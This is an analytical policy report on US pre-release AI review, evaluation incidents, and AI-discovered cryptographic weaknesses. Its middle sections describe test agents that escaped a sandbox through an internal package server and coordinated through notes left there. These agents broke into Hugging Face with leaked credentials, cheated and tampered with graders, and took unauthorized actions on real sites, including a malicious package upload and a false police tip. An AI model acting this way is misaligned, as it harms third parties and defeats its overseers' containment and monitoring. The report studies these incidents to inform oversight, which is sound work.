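On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the models. They went on general sale two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the models and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

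The public accounts leave out which tests CAISI ran, what result would have kept the model restricted, and whether OpenAI changed anything because of the tests. Anthropic at least described the new filter it built before Commerce lifted its order. Without similar details about GPT-5.6, outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days made the model safer or only gave officials time to satisfy themselves that it was safe enough.

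### A rulebook for the companies in the room

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with those three, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Everyone else had to rely on leaks, because the White House didn't plan to publish the document.

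Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

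The limit on employees could be the most useful of these rules. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before selling it, and most proposals for oversight had ignored that period. But a developer that wanted to keep using its model could apparently submit it later, or not at all.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, defends this in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He calls the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never suited to Chinese models, whose makers have no wish to please Washington. That is a fair account of what voluntary review can do, but excluding open-weight models limits what the review can achieve, because they are only months behind closed ones. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that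 officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Smaller developers complained that they couldn't tell whether the framework covered them. Makers of open models also worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Semafor noted before the meeting that companies that hadn't been briefed might have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't seen. It was also unclear whether any allied governments could be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

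### The attempt to get it published

Before the August meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote that companies needed "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House", as Fortune (2026) reported. Several senators also sent the administration a letter asking for information about the framework. On 9 September, 28 organizations signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped lead. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some portions of the framework might have to stay secret, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operation made public.

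Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and who could use them, without oversight from Congress. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

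On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* points out that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that came with the refusal:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
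- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, the only record the government listed on its legal authority.
- Emails to AI companies and one Commerce letter, 28 records in all, identifying trusted partners with clearance to use a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The government was dealing with lists of partners at least five weeks before it had a framework. The first record of this is from the day before OpenAI's preview, but it could equally concern Anthropic, which regained permission to serve its trusted partners that week.

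The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's comment to Axios in August, when asked about the framework, that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The June order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The national security exemption covers only properly classified material, so either someone classified the framework separately or the official was speaking imprecisely. The government also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

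### The accord and the new task force

By September the White House was also under pressure over AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" involve outside evaluators and a board with independent oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

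The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Independent auditors are to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. That assessment is relevant to the summer's incidents, but it leaves out most of what a cyber evaluation is for, because a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks might be working as intended.

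Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The NSA director was already deciding which models the framework covers, so intelligence officials now had two of the main federal roles in AI oversight. It is unclear how the task force relates to the framework, or whether it replaced the proposed board.

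### Licensing or cooperation

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system and that another administration might also have acted against Anthropic's models. But in his view, the export order showed every developer what could happen to a company that refused a request, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. He returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), so the two articles are one person's argument. Others reached a similar view separately. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the same shift on 30 June, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, called the framework a "de facto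 licensing regime".

Some evidence supports the administration's description of the process as cooperation. OpenAI publicly criticized the process and still got its general release within two weeks. The government is not known to have blocked the release of any model submitted under the framework. The leading companies helped shape the rules and may gain from them, since a trusted partner programme lets them supply important customers early. In *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026), Sean Cairncross, whose office refused to release the records, warns against overregulation and asks for closer work with industry.

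A licence normally involves a legal requirement, an official who can refuse it, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The framework imposes no legal requirement, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory version because the order invokes no statute. For GPT-5.6, though, officials influenced who could use the model and when everyone else could buy it, and a penalty for going ahead without their agreement was at least believable. Kessler's remark about the export bureau's "tools", made five days after GPT-5.6 went on sale, linked the voluntary path to export controls more directly than anything Conner cites.

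The best test of whether the framework is voluntary in practice would be a developer releasing a covered model without submitting it. The nearest example is Fable 5, which Anthropic launched without what officials called explicit approval. But that launch predates the framework, and a reported jailbreak set off the order, so the case doesn't show whether the lack of approval also mattered. Until a company declines a request and the government takes no action against it, developers with billions of dollars at stake will probably treat requests as requirements. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

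The arrangement gives those companies less protection than an ordinary licensing system usually would. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect a decision and contest a refusal. The June order limits how long the government has access to a model, but it sets no deadline for officials to respond and offers no appeal. Formally, a developer needs neither, because it can release the model whenever it likes. But a developer that doesn't feel free to do so is worse off than an applicant who has been refused a licence, because it has no appeal.

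### What needs to be secret

Some secrecy in the framework is easy to justify, and some of it protects nothing that an attacker could use.

| Part of the arrangement | Harm from publishing it | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Developers could train models on them, and some might reveal unfixed flaws | AISI publishes scores and test conditions but holds back the successful attacks |
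| Exact threshold scores | Attackers could look for the strongest model just below the line, and developers could aim for it | OpenAI publishes a written definition of Critical |
| Security arrangements during review | Thieves could use them to plan how to steal a model | |
| Names of trusted partners | Attackers would know where to look for access | Anthropic named Glasswing's 11 launch partners |
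| Who decides, by when, on what kind of evidence, and how to appeal | None that is apparent | The 2017 equities charter |

The threshold is the hardest of these. Attackers can already rank models from published evaluations, so publishing the exact score would tell them little. The risk that a developer will aim just below the threshold seems more serious. But scores depend heavily on the computing budget, so a developer can't judge whether its model is covered without knowing how the NSA runs the tests. The government could describe the threshold in words and publish the computing budget and number of attempts without revealing any of the tasks.

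It could also publish the criteria for choosing partners while keeping their names secret. Conner imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without public criteria.

The rules about who decides raise no such difficulty. The published equities charter names the members of its board, lists the questions they consider and sets their deadlines, while each flaw they discuss stays secret. That process deals with working methods of attack, which are at least as sensitive as anything likely to be in the framework's seven pages of procedure. The government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part of the framework for release. But the public June order already names the agencies and the official who makes the determination,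 and the leaks have described how the review works. The parts still secret probably include the limits on what the NSA may do with a company's model. Developers' customers and foreign governments have a strong interest in knowing those limits.

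## When tests reached real systems: the Hugging Face breach and the reporting gap

GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Biology has rules about what an experiment might teach people and separate rules for containing the pathogen in the laboratory. AI developers had mostly written their own containment rules.

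### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a program. As in AISI's tests, the usual safeguards were off. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that had internet access.

None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, rarely gave up. OpenAI's technical report describes how copies that should have been working separately left each other notes on the package server, exploited previously unknown flaws in it and got onto the internet. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers. They used credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, along with more unknown flaws, to run commands on 41 of Hugging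 Face's production servers, read some private data and download four private code repositories.

The break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already found a way to cheat and had the hidden text that marks a task as solved. Some kept looking for a proper solution because they had read online that the test also checked how a model got the text, although OpenAI's version did not.

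### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package server | An internal team noticed some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken over the package server | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its maker |
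| 7–8 July | Cyber evaluations restarted, and agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
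| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. In their open letter in August, OpenAI and others called for the kind of emergency help that Hugging Face had needed.

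OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary OpenAI published the same day, 26 August, says they "should have". The summary is more accurate, because on 27 June staff already knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package server to communicate and move around the network, and they let the test continue. The people who handled the July takeover of the server didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. They fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests two days later.

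OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The software may not do as well in the next incident, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what this one looked like. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

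The public had to wait longer for an explanation. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with how little OpenAI had published by 29 July. OpenAI's full report came four weeks later. It is unusually detailed about the company's own mistakes, and OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days at OpenAI's offices.

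### What other testers found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

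In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and notified the affected organizations on 27 July. The response was quick, but the earliest incident it knew of then dated from April. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a batch of records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment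 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Public-sector testers had the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of a capture-the-flag test. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was then its standard practice. It published its own report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default.

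On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a less serious set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world effects minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

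One of the sites belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", The Business Times reported.

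The false tip required no hacking, so a search limited to cyber evaluations would not have found it. A containment rule that covers only hacking tests would miss such cases too.

### What the law requires

Computer-misuse laws mainly target people who mean to break in. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without authorization, and under Britain's Computer Misuse Act the offender must know that the access is unauthorized. OpenAI wanted its models to attack practice targets on its own machines, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone there intended the attack on Hugging Face. The law doesn't treat a model as a person whose intent could count instead. Restarting the tests on 7 July, two days after finding the takeover, might support a civil claim for negligence, but carelessness alone doesn't amount to intent.

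California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the Hugging Face breach qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, and had disclosed it publicly by 21 July. It is doubtful that the breach qualified, though a company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way. Three of the law's four categories involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes tried to tamper with their records to fool the automatic graders, but found little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

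New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in these cases, because it too starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Under both laws, developers report to state officials rather than to the organizations whose systems need repair. Both laws apply to developers, so they don't cover a British public institute such as AISI.

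The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, after the breach. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

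By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, which cites Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Commission has no power over such tests because the AI Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. It fits OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to sell. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol much less well, since that model went on sale two days before the break-in. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the false tip.

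The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions" either, but that probably won't help the Commission much. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the models to reach Hugging Face. The Commission's better argument rests on the Act's main duty to reduce risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. If the exemption covered every test before release, that part of the duty would apply to very little. Developers also know least about a new model during these tests, and often run them with its safeguards switched off.

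### What containment rules for evaluations would specify

Biologists choose the containment level before an experiment starts, based on both the organism and the planned work. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, set out in a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing pressurized suits.

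The reporting rules for accidents also differ from California's. A US laboratory that works with certain listed pathogens must tell the government immediately if one gets past the main containment barriers, even if nobody falls ill, and follow up in writing within seven days. Under an equivalent rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorized internet access in May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

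Rules for cyber evaluations could specify:

- **The containment level.** It would depend on the model's expected ability, the safeguards removed and the computing budget. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they did more reasoning.
- **The barriers.** A high-risk test would have no route to the internet, even through shared services, and at least two independent barriers. Someone who didn't build the environment would check them before the test.
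- **The power to stop.** Someone on duty would have to pause the test after a serious alert unless they could quickly show that it was false.
- **Who hears about an escape.** The tester would tell any affected organization as soon as it could identify it, and a regulator by a fixed deadline.
- **Who must comply.** The rules would cover contractors and public institutes as well as developers.

An independent check would probably have caught the open connection behind Anthropic's four incidents. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A duty to stop after the June alert could have prevented it. Software can also act faster than staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

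Setting the right containment level is harder than in biology because a model, unlike a virus, may search for a way out when it is stuck on a task. Barriers that held last year's model may also not hold the next one. Testers have to choose the level before they know how capable the model is, since that is what the test is meant to measure. The safest approach is to start at the highest level and relax it once results justify it.

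However, strict containment makes tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a model without it may look less capable than it is. A stored copy of selected web pages would restore some realism, but the model could only read the pages. OpenAI now lets its high-risk tests use a service of this kind when necessary and blocks all other internet access.

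## The cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

A model can attack encryption using published papers and a mathematics program, without access to anyone's network, so tests of this skill raise few of the containment problems that led to the Hugging Face breach. The danger comes from the result, because a mathematical weakness affects everyone who uses the encryption method, no vendor can patch it, and replacing the method can take years.

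Anthropic announced cryptographic weaknesses found by AI three times in 2026 and handled each announcement differently. In July it published its attacks in full. In November it showed new results to the US government and outside cryptographers and published them two weeks later. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography in use. They had told the government first, and they kept both the methods and the names of the algorithms secret.

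### HAWK and a shortened AES

The July attacks came from Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK is post-quantum, meaning it is designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers, which could break most signature methods used today. NIST was considering HAWK for a new standard, and experts had been reviewing it for two years.

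HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A user publishes a scrambled description of a simple grid, and anyone who can unscramble it can forge the user's signature. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether an attacker could find one. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic reports that the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

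Larger versions of HAWK are still too hard to attack. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user was at risk.

The other attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 and which is the most widely used block cipher. With a 128-bit key, AES encrypts data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds. Even against seven rounds, the attacker still has to get the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks of text, which would take about 1.3 million billion years at a billion blocks a second.

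The AES result depended heavily on elicitation. At first the model refused to look for an attack on the grounds that no improvement was possible, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that it couldn't do the task. An Anthropic researcher told it to try harder and sent a few more encouraging messages, and about a week later it had found the attack. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because its code recovers a key.

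In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack. It also consulted academics about both results and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then released both papers, working code for the HAWK attack, and the model's written reasoning from the key part of the AES work. It held back details of some newer results until it had checked them. One of these was a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices.

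Publishing so much was easy to justify because neither attack endangered a system in use, and NIST holds public competitions so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on a design. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography that people depended on, a decision it had to make within months. It thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

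### The November lattice papers

Two standards that NIST has already adopted, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also rely on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature method. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM helps protect about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

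The security of these standards comes from equations that contain small errors. An attacker sees many equations of the form

*b* = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*s*ₘ + *e* (mod *q*),

knows every *a* and *b*, and wants to find the secret numbers *s*. The "mod *q*" means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. Without the small random error *e*, solving the equations would be school algebra. With it, nobody knows a practical method once there are hundreds of unknowns. To save space, the standards generate the *a* values in a regular pattern from blocks of 256 numbers, an arrangement known as a structured lattice.

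Anthropic's main result was an attack that uses a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the block size. With base-2 logarithms, this equals 2^((log *n*)²), so doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64 to 81. For an attack that takes 2^*n* steps, the exponent would rise from 256 to 512.

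This comparison describes how the difficulty grows and omits constants that make the attack infeasible in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so the slower growth doesn't directly weaken them. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break.

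The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none at all on lattices without the regular pattern. A separate attack on structured lattices runs on ordinary computers. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and its running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

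Anthropic shared its papers with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, the same day CIRG released its assessment. Anthropic had also told the US government before publication, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Nobody could have replaced ML-KEM in two weeks, but the delay gave independent experts time to work out what the result meant, so that a reader alarmed by the papers could find an explanation at once. Anthropic had written its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so the experts could concentrate on the consequences for real systems.

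CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations.

### Who sits in the review group

CIRG lists 21 members. Fourteen work at American universities, and others work in Switzerland, Germany, France and Singapore. The members include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, as well as several leading lattice specialists. Members serve in a personal capacity and offer advice on how to disclose a break and warn the people it affects.

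The group does not say that anyone appointed it, and its members appear to have organized it themselves. Kanchwala covered the launch under the headline *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, but Anthropic did decide which future members saw its papers early, and when.

Some members have a stake in the group's conclusions. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both of the standards that the group assessed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is also affiliated with Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and Justin Thaler of Georgetown is also affiliated with the investment firm a16z. The field is so small that a competent panel would be hard to assemble without ties like these. The group has published a list of them, but no rules for handling conflicts of interest alongside it.

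More seriously, CIRG sees only what companies choose to show it. It can't demand a paper, and nothing suggests that it has access to classified information, whereas the biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers got a secret briefing before its second vote. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the government about the December findings and mentioned no one else. CIRG's published assessment covers only the lattice papers.

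### The week of 30 November

*Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported CIRG's launch on a Sunday, when nobody had publicly confirmed any practical break. The official warnings came over the next six days.

| Date | What happened | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | CIRG announced itself after two weeks of rumours | Whether AI had broken anything |
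| 30 November | Anthropic published the lattice papers, and CIRG its assessment | How far others could improve the attack |
| 2 December | The NSA told operators of sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Three agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" | Whether the NSA was referring to the lattice papers |
| 3 December | Britain's NCSC confirmed a separate discovery about algorithms in use | Which algorithms, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer |
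| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found weaknesses, and the White House backed their statement | Which algorithms, and how badly weakened |

Rumours started around the time Anthropic shared its papers. People claimed on social media that AI had broken RSA, a widely used cryptographic method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Others thought AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it didn't concern RSA. He was right, but readers couldn't check this until Anthropic published.

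Then the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It named neither the companies nor the algorithms. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency also didn't say whether these discoveries went beyond the published ones. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the notice to Anthropic's lattice papers, which was a natural guess because they had appeared two days earlier.

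The guess was wrong, and it made the NSA's advice look odd. Anthropic had just become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the new standards over the long run, and now the NSA was telling people to adopt them quickly. A security manager who thought both announcements concerned lattices could reasonably have decided to wait.

The NSA could have prevented this by adding that the discoveries had nothing to do with lattices, as Britain did a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made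 the discovery to the NSA.

The American statements of 2 December also seemed to conflict. The NSA wanted immediate action, while a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director played down any immediate danger. Both could be right, because adversaries are already recording encrypted data to read later, so a slow upgrade does harm even if nobody can read the data yet. The joint statement's phrase "immediate and widespread" also does not rule out a threat to a few selected targets. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

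Investors had to guess what the discovery meant. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Bitcoin owners had particular reason to worry because the network uses digital signatures to prove who owns a coin, and no bank can reverse a theft. Anyone who knew about the discovery in advance could have made money from it, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

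On Saturday 5 December the companies and the government issued coordinated statements to calm the public. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and aren't an immediate threat to the public. A US official told Axios, "People don't need to hoard food."

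Most of this could have been published just as safely on Wednesday. The companies said they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when", but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. That may explain why the clearest account came three days after the warning.

### What defenders could do without the name

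An organization could do a lot of useful work without knowing which algorithm was weak. The NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, identify equipment they can't upgrade, and move their web services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings. TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. Otto adds that from 1 January 2027, new products bought for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

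Many websites also use hybrid encryption, which combines ML-KEM with an older method so that an attacker must defeat both to read the traffic. A weakness in the older method does not expose the traffic as long as ML-KEM remains secure. Ordinary users get this protection through automatic updates, and Whitehouse estimated that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

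ML-KEM keeps a connection secret, but proving who is at the other end takes a digital signature. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the government has until 2030 to replace the methods its most important systems use to agree on keys, and until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish the transition, although Otto gives 2030 as the final deadline.

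Without the name of the weak algorithm, defenders couldn't decide what to replace first. Suppose a bank has 10,000 systems, of which 2,000 use the weak algorithm, and can upgrade 2,000 a year. It could fix all the weak systems within a year if it knew which they were, but only about 400 of them if it had to choose at random. Defenders also couldn't tell whether longer keys would help, or which old messages to treat as exposed if someone had recorded them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that nobody had said whether the discoveries merely weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the algorithms completely.

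More useful advice would have revealed more to attackers. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several algorithms that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some systems. The NSA didn't say that any algorithm was broken, and none of the algorithms it wanted removed was approved for national security systems anyway. Still, anyone trying to identify the weak algorithm would have looked for clues in the guidance.

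The name of the affected cryptography may have stayed secret for only five days after the NSA's notice. On 7 December The New York Times cited unnamed sources who said the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, a common type of public-key encryption, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). If the report is right, attackers now know where to look, but defenders still have no official confirmation to base a budget on. None of the published accounts describes the method.

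### The case for withholding the method

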